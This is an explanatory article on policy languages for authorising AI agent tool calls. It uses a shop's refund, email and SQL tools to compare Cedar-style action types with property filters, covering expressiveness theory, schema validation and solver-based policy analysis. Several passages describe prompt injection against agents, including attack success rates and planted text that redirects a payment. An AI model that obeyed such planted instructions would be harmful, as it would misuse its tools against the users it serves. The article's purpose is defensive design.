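# Policy languages for authorising AI agent actions: rules on action types and rules on properties

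## What is decided when an agent asks to call a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, such as functions that search a database, send a message or move money. Authorisation is the decision whether a party may perform an operation. A policy engine is software that makes this decision by taking a request and a set of written rules, and returning allow or deny. Policy engines and the languages for writing their rules are much older than AI agents. The languages differ in what a rule can test. Some rules test only the kind of operation, such as issuing a refund, while others test the details of a request, such as the amount of the refund or the owner of the order. This difference determines which tool calls can be treated differently, and affects how easily anyone can check that the rules do what their author intended.

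### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

The language model inside an agent only produces text. A surrounding program, the orchestrator, reads the name of a tool and the arguments to pass to it from that text. The name and arguments together form a request known as a tool call. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the agent calls the tool get_weather with a single argument, the location "New York".

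The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers tools, and the client program around the model fetches the list and sends the calls. Each entry has a name, a description for the model to read, and an input schema that declares the arguments and their types. When the maintainers released a new version in July 2026, the main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

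An input schema defines the form of a call but not who may make it. If the schema defines a refund amount as a number, 40 and 40,000 are both valid. The specification requires servers to implement access controls and recommends that a person be able to refuse any call, but it leaves the rules to whoever runs the server.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Rules written into a model's instructions are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or a customer's email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces this weakness to the way language models work. Heeplains that a database engine can keep commands and data apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text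 and has no such boundary to enforce. The paper therefore recommends assuming that an attacker can steer the model, and constraining what the system does with safeguards that contain no language model and behave the same way every time.

Models have since become much harder to fool. The Decoder reported that in a 2026 test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. They never succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But 2 percent is still a lot for an agent that can pay out money, because an attacker can keep trying.

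The check is also needed when nobody is attacking the system. *Fine-grained* authorisation means rules that go below the level of whole applications, and *Fine-Grained Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the need for it with an employee who asks an office assistant to take care of last week's expenses. The assistant's credentials cover the approve_expense tool, so it approves them, although the employee has no authority to approve anything. A perfectly robust model would have done the same, because nothing in the system checked what this employee was allowed to do.

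AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, about Amazon's platform for agents, considers the alternatives to a single checkpoint between an agent and its tools. A fixed workflow removes the uncertainty but also most of the reason for using an agent. Asking a person to approve each call leads to approval fatigue. Checks in each tool's code are more reliable than instructions to the model, but they spread the rules across many programs, where nobody can audit them together. The model can affect the world only through the orchestrator, so a single checkpoint on that route works regardless of what the model has read or got wrong, provided that every call passes through it.

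This checkpoint can sit in a gateway, a program that relays calls from agents to tool servers. It involves a decision point, the policy engine that evaluates the rules, and an enforcement point, which stops the call or lets it through. *Authorization API 1.0*, by Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, standardises the request that an enforcement point sends to a decision point. The standard, known as AuthZEN, became final in January 2026, according to Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards*.

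When a model calls a tool through a gateway, it picks the tool and fills in the arguments. The gateway holds the call and combines it with the access token, a signed record of who is logged in, to build an authorisation request. The engine evaluates the request against the rules, and the gateway forwards the call to the tool server only if the engine allows it. The draft *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) describes this arrangement for MCP and lets the tool server consult the engine itself where there is no gateway. The agent's client program may also consult the engine, but the server might not trust that program and can still run its own check.

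A system can also apply its rules earlier, when the agent fetches its list of tools. *Fine-Grained Tool Authorization for AI Agents* treats this check as mandatory, on the ground that an attacker cannot manipulate a model into using a tool that was never disclosed to it. Amazon's gateway also leaves out tools that its rules would always refuse. But filtering the list only controls whether a user gets a tool at all. Two managers with approval limits of $1,000 and $10,000 both need approve_expense on the list, and only a check at the time of the call, when the arguments are known, can treat them differently.

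### The four parts of a request

The running example from here on is a customer-service agent for an online shop. It has three tools:

- process_refund(order, amount) pays money back to a customer.
- send_email(to, body) sends a message from the shop's account.
- run_sql(query) runs a query, written in the database language SQL, on the customer database.

Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed, divides an authorisation request into four parts, and most of the work on agents follows the same division under one set of names or another. The principal is who asks. The action is what they ask to do. The resource is the thing they want to do it to, and the context is a record of the circumstances. For the shop's agent, the arguments that do not identify the resource go into the context:

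| Tool call | Principal | Action | Resource | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| process_refund("12345", 450) | support agent | process_refund | order 12345 | amount: 450 |
| send_email("ana@example.com", "Your refund…") | support agent | send_email | the shop's mail account | recipient and text |
| run_sql("SELECT …") | support agent | run_sql | the customer database | text of the query |

The details of a tool call can be laid out in the request in different ways. In a worked example from AWS, a $450 refund on order 12345 becomes a request whose resource is the gateway and whose context contains the order number and the amount. Gazitt and colleagues allow an action to have properties of its own, so a library's extend-loan action can include the period of two weeks. In the MCP draft by Tulshibagwale and Olivier, the tool's name becomes the action unless the tool's developer specifies something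 else, and an argument such as a customer number can become the resource. The layout matters for any rule that mentions only the action and the resource, because such a rule can single out order 12345 if the order is the resource but not if the gateway is.

Specifying the principal takes some care because an agent usually acts for somebody. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, want the request to identify both the user and the agent, so that a rule can depend on either. Leaving out the user risks the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad privileges uses them for someone who lacks them. The expense assistant above is an example.

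A rule can also rely on some parts of a request more than others. The user's identity comes from the access token, and the model cannot alter it. The model supplies the arguments, but a rule can still test an argument safely if the tool acts on that same value. If the engine allows only amounts under $500, and the tool pays exactly the amount in the call, a manipulated model cannot exceed the limit by misstating the amount. An argument that only describes something is less reliable. One sample rule in AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* forbids viewing results when the argument "sensitivity" is "high". The rule works if the tool uses that argument to select which results to return. If the argument is only a label, the model can get around the rule by writing "low". Descriptive facts, such as who owns an order or whether a manager has approved it, have to come from the shop's own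 records.

### Permit, forbid and default deny

A rule in this model has an effect, permit or forbid, and a description of the requests it covers. In Cedar, the engine denies a request if any forbid rule covers it. Otherwise, the engine allows the request if any permit rule covers it. If no rule covers the request, the engine denies it, which is called default deny.

Suppose the shop permits refunds under $500 and forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, a pair of rules that AWS also uses. A $450 refund on last week's order goes through. A $750 refund on the same order fails because no rule permits it. A $450 refund on a year-old order fails because the forbid rule overrides the permit rule, whichever the engine reads first. Even with default deny, the forbid rule protects against later mistakes. If a colleague adds a rule permitting all refunds, the 90-day limit still applies.

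If a rule refers to a field that the request lacks, Cedar skips the rule and reports the error alongside its decision. Cedar's designers considered denying every request on which any rule produces an error, but rejected the idea because one faulty rule added to a hundred good ones could stop a working application. Because Cedar also skips forbid rules that produce errors, an application that depends on its forbid rules should check the error reports.

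Three older approaches to access control base their decisions on different information. Role-based access control grants permissions to roles, such as manager, and people get the permissions of the roles they hold. Attribute-based access control tests attributes of the user, the resource, the action and the circumstances. Relationship-based access control looks for a chain of relationships between the user and the resource. For example, Alice may approve an expense because she manages the person who submitted it.

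### One refund rule, two designs

The shop's rule in English is that the support agent may issue refunds under $500. One way to write it is to dispatch on action types. An action type is a named kind of operation that a rule can mention, and in this design the name alone selects the rules that apply. The unit of such a rule is the action–resource pair: it covers a kind of operation on some resource, and the other arguments play no part. Since process_refund covers refunds of every size, the shop has to create a narrower type:

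```
permit
    principal:  support_agent
    action:     process_small_refund
    resource:   any order
```

The other way is to filter on properties. A property filter is a condition on attributes of the principal, the resource, the arguments or the context. In its purest form there is just one action type for everything, a catch-all action, and the tool's name is one more piece of data to test:

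```
permit
    principal:  support_agent
    action:     call_tool
    resource:   any order
    when        tool = "process_refund"
                and arguments.amount < 500
```

Both rules can let through the same refunds. In the first design, other code has to make sure that process_small_refund never pays out $500 or more. That code might be the tool itself, or a gateway that checks the amount and picks the action type. An auditor reading the rule sees the action's name but has to look elsewhere for the limit. If the shop lowers the limit to $300, a programmer changes the code and the rule stays the same. In the second design, the limit is in the rule, so a reader can check it and easily find a mistake. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less", but its rule tests for an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails.

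Most policy languages, including Cedar and Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent engine, allow both styles, and a natural rule for the shop mixes them:

```
permit
    principal:  support_agent
    action:     process_refund
    resource:   any order
    when        amount < 500
```

Here the action type separates refunds from emails and queries, and the property filter separates small refunds from large ones. The policy designer therefore chooses, for each distinction, whether to give it a name or leave it to a condition. Names have a practical advantage when a schema declares which principals, resources and argument fields belong to each action type. The action is then typed, so software can reject a rule that tests the "amount" of an email before the rule goes into use. A catch-all action allows much less of this checking because its arguments may have any shape.

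Experience from before agents favours many narrow action types over a few broad ones. Cedar's *Prefer fine-grained permissions in the model* warns that designers often start with broad actions such as Read and Write and regret it, because splitting them later means changing both the application and the rules. It recommends defining narrow actions from the start, such as listing a folder and viewing a file, and grouping them for users who want only the broad choice. This advice applies to different kinds of action, of which an application has a limited number. Refund limits differ only in amount, and a shop that used action types to set a separate limit for every employee would need a new type for each threshold.

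The infrastructure around agents makes a tool's name easier to use in authorisation than its arguments. Since the July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol (MCP), every tool call sent over the web repeats the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the message. MCP lists authorisation as one use for this header. A server can have chosen arguments copied into headers too, but only if they are text, whole numbers or true-or-false values, so a refund amount in dollars and cents can't be copied if it is declared as a general number. The proposal behind the change warns that copied arguments may reflect the influence of a model or a malicious client, and MCP forbids treating them as trusted input for security decisions. A gateway that reads a customer account number from a header must still check it against the permissions of the logged-in user.

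The tool's name is not enough to decide calls to the other two tools. A send_email call might send a message to the customer or send the customer's address to a stranger, so a useful rule has to check the recipient. The argument to run_sql is itself hard to check, because a query that reads a single order and one that deletes the whole table both arrive as a string of text. A rule can compare an amount with 500, but a simple comparison can't establish whether a query is harmless, because that depends on what the database would do with the text.

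## Theory of expressiveness: which requests each design can tell apart

Suppose the shop's agent asks for two refunds on order 12345, one for $40 and one for $40,000. Both requests have the same principal (the support agent), the same action (process_refund) and the same resource (the order). Only the amount differs, which is in the context. A rule that tests only principal, action and resource therefore covers both requests or neither.

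Adding more rules of this kind does not help. A request is a tuple (p, a, r, c) of principal, action, resource and context. If no rule depends on c, the engine's answer is some function f(p, a, r). A new forbid rule or a different default changes f, but the two refunds have the same p, a and r, so they still get the same answer. Permitting both lets the $40,000 go out (an over-grant), and refusing both leaves a customer without the $40 they are owed (an over-denial).

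*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, while text planted by an attacker proposes the same payment to another account. Even a rule that limits the amount would treat the two calls alike, and only a rule that checks the recipient can tell them apart.

The shop can treat the two requests differently under these rules only by giving them different names in a part of the request that the rules check. It could use a separate action type, such as process_small_refund, or a separate resource, such as "the small-refunds account".

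### Counting the classes

The number of names depends on how many properties matter and on how many principals get different rules. Say the shop cares about three yes/no properties: whether the amount is under $500, whether the order is under 90 days old, and whether the customer in the conversation owns the order. These divide refunds into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. *Towards a Theory for Semantics and Expressiveness Analysis of Rule-Based Access Control Models* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2021) calls each class a minterm, a term from digital circuit design. In this theory, n conditions give 2ⁿ minterms, and a policy divides them into permitted and denied ones.

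The table shows the eight classes under two sets of rules. The support agent may pay only if all three answers are yes, and a supervisor may pay whenever the customer owns the order.

| Under $500 | Under 90 days | Customer owns order | Support agent | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | allow | allow |
| yes | yes | no | deny | deny |
| yes | no | yes | deny | allow |
| yes | no | no | deny | deny |
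| no | yes | yes | deny | allow |
| no | yes | no | deny | deny |
| no | no | yes | deny | allow |
| no | no | no | deny | deny |

Two classes can share an action type if every principal gets the same answer for both. Only three pairs of answers occur in the table, so three types are enough here. A single policy for everybody needs two types, one for allowed refunds and one for the rest. With three principals, all eight types may be necessary, for example if one clerk's limit depends only on the amount, a second clerk's only on the age of the order, and a third clerk's only on ownership.

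Adding refund limits increases the number of action types. Ten different limits divide the amounts into 11 bands, which combine with the other two properties to give 44 classes. With property filters, the shop still writes three conditions and stores each employee's limit as a number in that employee's record.

Filters can also require exponentially many rules. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) note in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* that n yes/no attributes can require up to 2ⁿ roles in a role-based system and up to 2ⁿ rules in an attribute-based one. The number of rules grows this large when the properties interact so irregularly that few classes can share a rule. They recommend using roles for stable attributes, such as a person's position, and rules for attributes that change often, such as the time of day. If four of ten attributes are stable and six change often, this takes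 at most 16 roles and 64 rules, instead of up to 1,024 of either. The same arithmetic supports the refund rule that combines an action type with a filter on the amount.

Eight classes allow 2⁸ = 256 different policies, and some filter languages cannot express them all. Masoumzadeh and colleagues prove that permit rules with default deny can express all 256 if a condition can also require a property to be absent. Each rule can then match a single class. If conditions can only require properties to be present, permit rules can express only 20 of the policies.

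Forbid rules that override permit rules fill only part of this gap. Masoumzadeh and colleagues give the example of a university where current students may open all the coursework for their course, and former students may open it unless it is restricted. A forbid rule on restricted coursework would also block current students, because it would override their permit rule. The university needs a "not restricted" condition. Cedar's conditions can use "unless" and "not", so it can express all 256 policies.

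### Translating each design into the other

A property filter can express any rule on action types, because its conditions can test the tool's name, as the catch-all refund rule did.

The reverse translation works when there are finitely many attributes, each with finitely many values. *A Comparison of Logical-Formula and Enumerated Authorization Policy ABAC Models* (Biswas, Sandhu and Krishnan, 2016) shows that lists and formulas can then express the same policies. In its example, a rule for users over 18 and under 25 becomes a list of six entries, one for each age from 19 to 24. The lists may be long. A rule for refunds under $500, counted in cents, would take 49,999 entries.

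Sorting the requests first makes the list much shorter. The shop could compile its filters into action types as follows:

1. Collect every condition that the rules test. Here there are three.
2. Have the gateway evaluate all three on each incoming refund.
3. Have it choose the action type that stands for that combination of answers, such as refund_small_recent_owned.
4. Write rules that list, for each principal, the permitted types.

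The engine now makes the same decisions the filters would have made, but the conditions have moved into the gateway's code. If the shop uses only two types, the gateway makes the whole decision and the engine merely repeats it.

### What "more expressive" means

Access-control theory ran into this difficulty long before agents. Informally, one model is at least as expressive as another if it can represent every policy that the other can, and strictly more expressive if the reverse does not hold. To prove such claims, researchers often showed how to imitate one model with an implementation of the other and some surrounding code. Tripunitara and Li (2007), in *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models*, point out that the surrounding code can imitate the model by itself, without ever consulting the implementation. They argue that almost all models are equivalent by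 this test, even with some natural restrictions on the code. The two-type gateway relies on surrounding code in the same way.

Tripunitara and Li therefore propose a stricter test, the state-matching reduction. They describe an access-control system by its states (the permissions and data in force), the queries one can ask about a state, and the permitted changes between states. A translation must give each query a fixed counterpart in the other system. For every state that either system can reach, the other must be able to reach a state where all corresponding queries have the same answers. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to preserve the answers to a broad class of security questions, such as whether Bob can ever get write access to a file while Alice has an account.

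The refund rules fail this test once the limit can change. Suppose the translation turns a query about a $450 refund into a query about process_small_refund. While the limit is $500, both designs give the same answers. If the policy author lowers it to $300, the filter refuses $450 and still allows $250, but both queries translate to process_small_refund, which can have only one answer. The translation would work only if the shop had created separate types in advance for every limit it might choose. The two designs are therefore equally expressive for a single unchanging policy, but filters are strictly more expressive than a fixed, finite list of action types if authors may set any limit.

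This standard is demanding, and not all researchers use it. *Decomposing, Comparing, and Synthesizing Access Control Expressiveness Simulations* (Garrison and Lee, 2015) found that definitions in the literature varied so widely that published results appeared to contradict each other. Some definitions let the translation depend on the next query, which cannot be known in advance in a working system. Garrison and Lee recommend choosing a definition that suits the deployment. A shop whose refund limit is written into law could reasonably accept a weaker definition than a shop that revises its limits every month.

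### Differences that remain when the decisions agree

Even when both designs make the same decisions, a programmer classifies the requests if the rules are on action types, while whoever writes the rules classifies them if the rules are on properties. This difference matters a good deal to a shop that lets its finance department edit the rules but not the gateway.

The designs also differ in what anyone can check in advance. With a list of types, a reviewer can look up who may issue small refunds. Kuhn and colleagues regarded this as the main advantage of roles, because working out one person's permissions from attribute rules could mean running a large set of them. Automated policy analysis has since made attribute rules easier to check. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) translates rules into logical formulas, so that a solver can prove whether two sets of rules allow the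 same requests. Such a proof covers only what the rules contain. A solver can prove that a filter never allows refunds of $500 or more, but it cannot prove the same for process_small_refund, because the gateway's code makes that comparison.

Default deny also protects the two designs differently, because a gateway that sorts requests into types needs its own default. If its code checks for large refunds and calls everything else small, a refund with no amount gets the type process_small_refund, and the engine permits it. A Cedar permit rule that tests the amount would not apply to that request, so the engine would refuse it.

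### Comparing one entity with another

"The customer owns the order" is harder to turn into a list than "amount under 500" because it compares two entities rather than a field and a constant. Cutler and colleagues use a to-do application to show how Cedar expresses such a comparison. One rule lets any user perform any action on a list if `resource.owner == principal`, meaning that the list's owner is the user making the request. The rule also covers users who sign up later.

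Suppose the shop wants to let customers view their own orders using action types alone. The gateway assigns each request one of 100 types, based on the tool and the order. Once 101 customers have placed orders, at least two customers' orders must share a type. If Ana is one of those customers, rules that let her view her own orders also let her view the other customer's. Rules could name individual orders instead, but then every sale would need a new rule, and the policy would duplicate the order database. Biswas and colleagues mention ownership as an attribute whose set of values can grow indefinitely, and they limit their result to attributes with finite ranges.

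The shop can get round this by having trusted code make the comparison. The gateway looks up the order's owner, compares it with the logged-in customer, and either picks the type view_own_order or adds a yes/no field to the context. Such a field is a derived attribute, a simple value computed from a more complicated request so that a rule can test it. The table of eight classes relied on one, since it treated ownership as a yes or no. Writing code for one comparison is easy, but an office system may also need to check whether two people are in the same team, whether one manages the other and whether a document's editors include the user, and each of these relations needs more code outside the rules.

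### How often policies need such comparisons

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) built a prototype that decides which tools and services may serve an agent's goal, and gave it its own small rule language. At first, a rule could only compare one field with a constant. In a test from September 2026, Chernov tried to express two published collections of policies in the language.

The first collection was the Gatekeeper library, 49 policies that control what may run on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. The original language could express 3 of them. Most of the others check every item in a list, for instance whether each container (a packaged program) comes from an approved source. After Chernov added list checks, the language could express 28. The remaining 21 needed counts, sums or general text patterns.

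The language did worse on Cedar's example policies, even with these additions. By Chernov's reading, it could express 8 of 35 conditions. It could not express another 24 because they compare the attributes of two entities. The sample is small, and examples written to illustrate a language may use more of its features than everyday rules do. Still, the result suggests that a simple filter language for agents may be too limited if it has only fields and constants.

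Chernov also reports that the prototype agreed with Cedar on 78 of 81 decisions, but this figure covers much less. It comes from one example, a streaming service's rules about who may watch what, and only from the part that the language could express. Chernov translated the rules by hand, listed every combination of principal, action and resource in the example, and treated the decisions of Cedar's own engine as correct. The prototype matched all 71 refusals and 7 of the 10 permissions. A program that refused everything would have scored 71 out of 81. The three errors were refusals of requests that Cedar permits under time-dependent rules, so the incomplete translation erred only by refusing too much.

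The exercise also exposed a fault in the prototype's default, which was to allow any request that no rule refused, as Kubernetes admission policies do. Permit rules have no effect under that default, so the prototype would have allowed every request that the forbid rules in Cedar's policies did not match. Chernov had to change the model before the comparison made sense.

### Three changes and their effects

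Tools and labels change after the rules are written. The effect of a change depends on what a rule tests and whether it permits or forbids. The table assumes that requests are denied by default and that property rules do not mention the tool's name.

| Change | Permit by action type | Forbid by action type | Permit by property | Forbid by property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | stays blocked | not covered | may be available at once | may be covered at once |
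| Tool renamed | calls fail | rule lapses | no effect | no effect |
| Property mislabelled | no effect | no effect | may allow too much or too little | may block too little or too much |

Suppose the shop adds a tool called issue_store_credit(customer, amount). A rule that permits process_refund does not cover it, so the tool stays blocked until somebody adds a rule permitting it. A rule that forbids trainees from using process_refund doesn't cover it either, so if another rule permits trainees to do everything else, they can issue store credit.

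A rule that permits any call with an amount under $500 also permits such calls to a new tool, such as one that issues store credit, as soon as it goes live, even though nobody has decided to allow them. The ownership rule in Cedar's to-do example is similarly broad. It names no action, so it covers actions that developers add later. This breadth is an advantage in a forbid rule. A ban on any payment of $500 or more applies to store credit from the first day, as long as the new tool also calls its argument "amount". If the developer calls it "value", Cedar skips the ban because the field is missing. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes IntentFlow, a checker that sits between a model and its tools. The hardened version of IntentFlow avoids both problems by blocking every unknown tool.

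Renaming process_refund to refund_order stops any rule that uses the old name from matching. If a permit rule stops matching, refunds stop and staff notice within the hour. A forbid rule can fail unnoticed, because if a broad permit rule covers the new name, the banned refunds go through and nobody complains. This makes forbid rules on tool names the most fragile of the four kinds.

A schema helps catch rules that are out of date after a tool is renamed. Cedar's validator warns about rules that can never apply, so once the schema lists only refund_order, it flags a rule about the old action. A condition such as tool = "process_refund" gets no such warning if the schema declares the tool's name as ordinary text, because the name could then be any text. Renaming the tool doesn't affect property rules that ignore its name, but renaming the argument "amount" would break them in the same two ways.

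Mislabelling affects property rules most directly. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents in which tools can be labelled read-only. In read-only mode, the software refuses every tool without the label. If a developer labels delete_customer read-only by mistake, this rule does not refuse it, and a rule that permits all read-only tools would grant access to it. Leaving the label off a search tool causes needless refusals under both rules.

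A wrong label cannot affect rules on plain tool names, because those rules ignore the label. It can affect rules on compiled action types if the gateway uses the label to choose the type. The action then gets the wrong type, while the rules still look correct. An attacker might also mislabel a tool on purpose. Chernov considers someone who registers a malicious service with an inflated trust level, and recommends that only authorised operators be able to edit the register.

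Automatic labelling is not yet reliable enough to use alone. IntentFlow applies strict checks to "authority-bearing" arguments, which determine whom or what a call reaches or what authority it uses. The recipient of an email is one example. When developers have not declared these arguments, the software infers them from names and context. In a test on 150 arguments from six outside connectors, it missed 25.9 percent of the authority-bearing ones, and arguments missed this way skip the strict checks. Ameur and colleagues used declared labels in their main experiments, so those results do not include this source of error.

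### Arguments that are programs

The properties so far were all fields or simple facts that code could look up, but no field records whether a query passed to run_sql changes the database.

Having trusted code parse a query into its grammatical structure works better than searching its text. A rule against the word DELETE would block a harmless search for complaints that mention "delete", and would allow DROP TABLE, which removes a whole table. IntentFlow parses queries and blocks those that change data or table structure, contain several statements, or use UNION to append the results of another query. Parsing can also supply derived attributes, such as the kind of statement and the tables it mentions, for an ordinary rule to test.

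Parsing a query does not always show what it will do. In some databases a SELECT statement, which normally only reads, can call a stored function that writes, so the checker has to refuse functions it does not recognise. The shop can also connect the agent through a read-only database account. This works well because the database enforces the restriction while running the query, so nobody has to predict what the query will do.

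Shell commands, which run programs and handle files, are harder still. The shell is a full programming language, and a command can start other programs that interpret their arguments in their own ways. Rice's theorem implies that no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it will do a given harmful thing. A checker that never approves a harmful command must therefore refuse some harmless ones.

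*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) describes a more practical problem, which is that a checker approves its own reading of a command while the shell acts on another. Its remedy is to turn the text into a typed plan once, then check and execute that same plan. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets a similar requirement, that software should approve a command only if it reads the command exactly as the shell will, and lists this as an open problem in Joshi's own software.

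Expressing a program as a typed plan, with named operations and separate arguments, lets ordinary rules test it. The shop can get much the same benefit by replacing run_sql with narrow tools such as get_order(order) and list_orders(customer). Every argument is then a plain value, and a rule can compare the order's owner with the customer who is asking. The agent becomes less flexible, because it can no longer answer questions about the data that the developers did not foresee.

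## Formal properties and speed of Cedar and Rego

When every argument is a plain value, Cedar and Rego can both express the shop's rules and reach the same decisions. Software can prove much more about Cedar rules than Rego rules before the first request arrives, because Cedar's designers left out loops and other features that make rules slow to run or hard to reason about. Rego is a general language for computing answers from data, so its users can write almost any rule.

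### The two parts of a Cedar rule

After the word permit or forbid, a Cedar rule has a scope and then, optionally, conditions. The scope restricts the principal, the action and the resource, but only by naming them, naming a group they belong to, or giving their type. The conditions, in "when" and "unless" clauses, can test attributes of all three and of the context. The refund rule uses both parts:

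```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"support",
    action == Action::"process_refund",
    resource is Order
)
when { context.amount < 500 };
```

Cedar's ordinary numbers are whole, so a shop that refunds odd cents would count in cents or use Cedar's separate decimal type.

AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* assigns role-based rules to the scope and attribute-based rules to the conditions. A reader can therefore quickly see which design a rule follows. A rule with no conditions works on action types alone, and a rule with an unrestricted scope filters only on properties.

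The scope also lets the engine skip most rules. Cutler and colleagues index each rule by the principal and resource in its scope, using "any" where the scope names none. For each request, the engine pairs the principal, each of its groups and "any" with the resource, each of its containers and "any", and looks up every pair. If an employee belongs to two groups and an order sits in one folder, that makes 4 × 3 = 12 lookups, however many rules the shop has. Cutler and colleagues proved that this selection, known as slicing, never omits a rule that could match. But their index doesn't cover actions or conditions, so the engine still evaluates a rule like "nobody may pay out $500 or more" on every request.

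### Type-checking rules against a schema

TinyTodo, the to-do application in Cutler and colleagues' examples, has users, teams and lists. Five rules govern it:

- Any user may create a list and see which lists they own.
- A list's owner may do anything with it.
- Administrators may do anything.
- A list's readers and editors may view it.
- Interns may not create lists.

A shortened version of its schema shows what each action applies to:

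```
entity Team;
entity User in [Team];
entity Application;
entity List { owner: User, editors: Team, readers: Team };

action GetList appliesTo { principal: User, resource: List };
action CreateList appliesTo { principal: User, resource: Application };
```

The rule about viewing lists looks like this in Cedar:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"GetList", resource)
when { principal in resource.editors || principal in resource.readers };
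```

For each permitted combination of action, principal type and resource type, Cedar's validator replaces the variable `action` with the actual action and checks that every operation suits the types involved. The shortened schema has two such combinations: a user viewing a list, and a user creating a list in the application.

When a user views a list, the rule passes because the resource has editors and readers, both are teams, and a user can belong to a team. When a user creates a list, the resource is the application, which has no readers, so the condition would cause an error. But the rule requires the action to be GetList, and here it is CreateList. The validator gives this comparison a special type that means "certainly false" and ignores whatever follows it, because the engine would never evaluate that part. Without this step, the validator would reject a valid rule. If a rule is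 certainly false in every combination, the validator warns that it can never apply.

The ownership rule names no action, so its condition, `resource is List && resource.owner == principal`, has to make sense for every action. Without `resource is List`, the rule would fail the check for CreateList, because that action's resource is an application, which has no owner.

Validation time grows with the number of combinations. There are usually few types of principal, and Cedar's designers recommend giving each action a single type of resource. The time is then roughly proportional to n × a, where n is the size of the rules and a is the number of actions. A gateway with twice as many tools takes about twice as long to validate the same rules, but validation runs when somebody edits the rules, so it doesn't delay any tool call.

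### How named actions make filters checkable

Cedar's validator checks each action separately, using that action's own set of arguments, so it can reject a rule that tests the amount of an email. If the rule first checks for an amount with `context has amount`, the validator finds that this check is always false for an email and warns that the rule can never apply.

With a catch-all action, all the tools have to share one declaration:

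```
action call_tool appliesTo {
    principal: Agent,
    resource: Gateway,
    context: {
        tool: String,
        amount?: Long,
        to?: String,
        body?: String,
        query?: String
    }
};
```

The question marks make the arguments optional, since no tool uses all of them. The validator now accepts a rule that permits send_email when an amount is present and under 500, although send_email never has an amount. Every rule on refunds also needs a `has` check, even though every refund has an amount. If one tool's "order" is a number and another's is text, the two can't share a field.

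The shop could avoid some of these problems by giving each tool's arguments their own optional record, such as `refund` or `email`. The schema would then define each record's fields for the validator. But the record's name would serve as an action type, and the schema would not guarantee that a call with the tool name "send_email" includes the `email` record.

### What a successful check guarantees

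According to Cedar's documentation, if a rule passes validation and a request fits the schema, evaluating the rule can fail in only three ways: a sum is too large for a 64-bit number, the data lacks an entity the rule refers to, or, if the author has turned off the default strict mode, an IP address or decimal is badly formed. Cedar's developers proved this with Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them. They then compared the Lean version of Cedar with the working version, written in Rust, on huge numbers of random inputs. Cutler and colleagues report that this testing uncovered nearly two dozen bugs.

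The guarantee depends on steps that an application can skip. Validation is optional, and the engine will evaluate rules that fail it, according to Cedar's reference on operators. AWS's *API ValidationSettings* describes a strict mode in Amazon's hosted version that blocks a rule from being stored if it fails validation. The engine also doesn't use the schema when it decides a request. If the schema declares an employee's job level as a number and the application sends the word "admin", a valid rule that compares the level with 8 produces an error and the engine skips it. This matters for agents because a model writes the arguments. A gateway that relies on validated rules should also check each request against the schema, using the functions Cedar provides. After a change to the schema, the shop needs to validate all its rules again.

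Validation helps even teams that test their rules well. The blog One Cloud Please gives an example in *Cedar: Avoiding the cracks* (2023). A rule lets people log in from the main site, or from anywhere if they have an emergency account, but its author has misspelt the name of the attribute that marks such accounts. Cedar skips the second half of an "or" when the first half is true, so logins from the main site work and nobody notices the mistake until someone tries to use an emergency account from elsewhere and can't get in. With a schema, the validator finds the misspelling when the author saves the rule.

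### Proving how an edit changes permissions

A rule can pass all these checks and still allow the wrong requests. Cedar's tools answer questions about what rules allow by translating the rules into logical formulas and passing these to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

Suppose the shop lowers its refund limit from $500 to $300. The software first searches for requests that only the old rule allows, using the solver to look for an amount under $500 but not under $300. The solver might return $300. The software then searches for requests that only the new rule allows, which would need an amount under $300 but not under $500. The solver proves that no such amount exists, so the new rule is strictly tighter. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced an open-source version of these tools, lists four possible results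 of a comparison: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, which means each version allows something that the other refuses.

Cutler and colleagues show how this can catch a failed attempt to simplify TinyTodo's rules. One rule lets any user create lists and see which lists they own, while a forbid rule stops interns from creating lists. The simplified version drops the forbid rule and makes an exception in the permit rule instead:

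```
permit (
    principal,
    action in [Action::"CreateList", Action::"GetOwnedLists"],
    resource == Application::"TinyTodo"
)
unless { principal in Team::"interns" };
```

The solver finds that the two versions differ when Aaron, an intern, asks which lists he owns. The original rules allow this request because the forbid rule only covers creating lists. The new version denies it because the exception covers both actions. If the author limits the exception to CreateList, the solver proves the two versions equivalent.

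Cutler and colleagues left TinyTodo's rule for administrators out of this comparison. With that rule included, even the corrected version would differ from the original, because it would let an intern who was also an administrator create lists. An exception in one permit rule doesn't limit other permit rules the way a forbid rule does.

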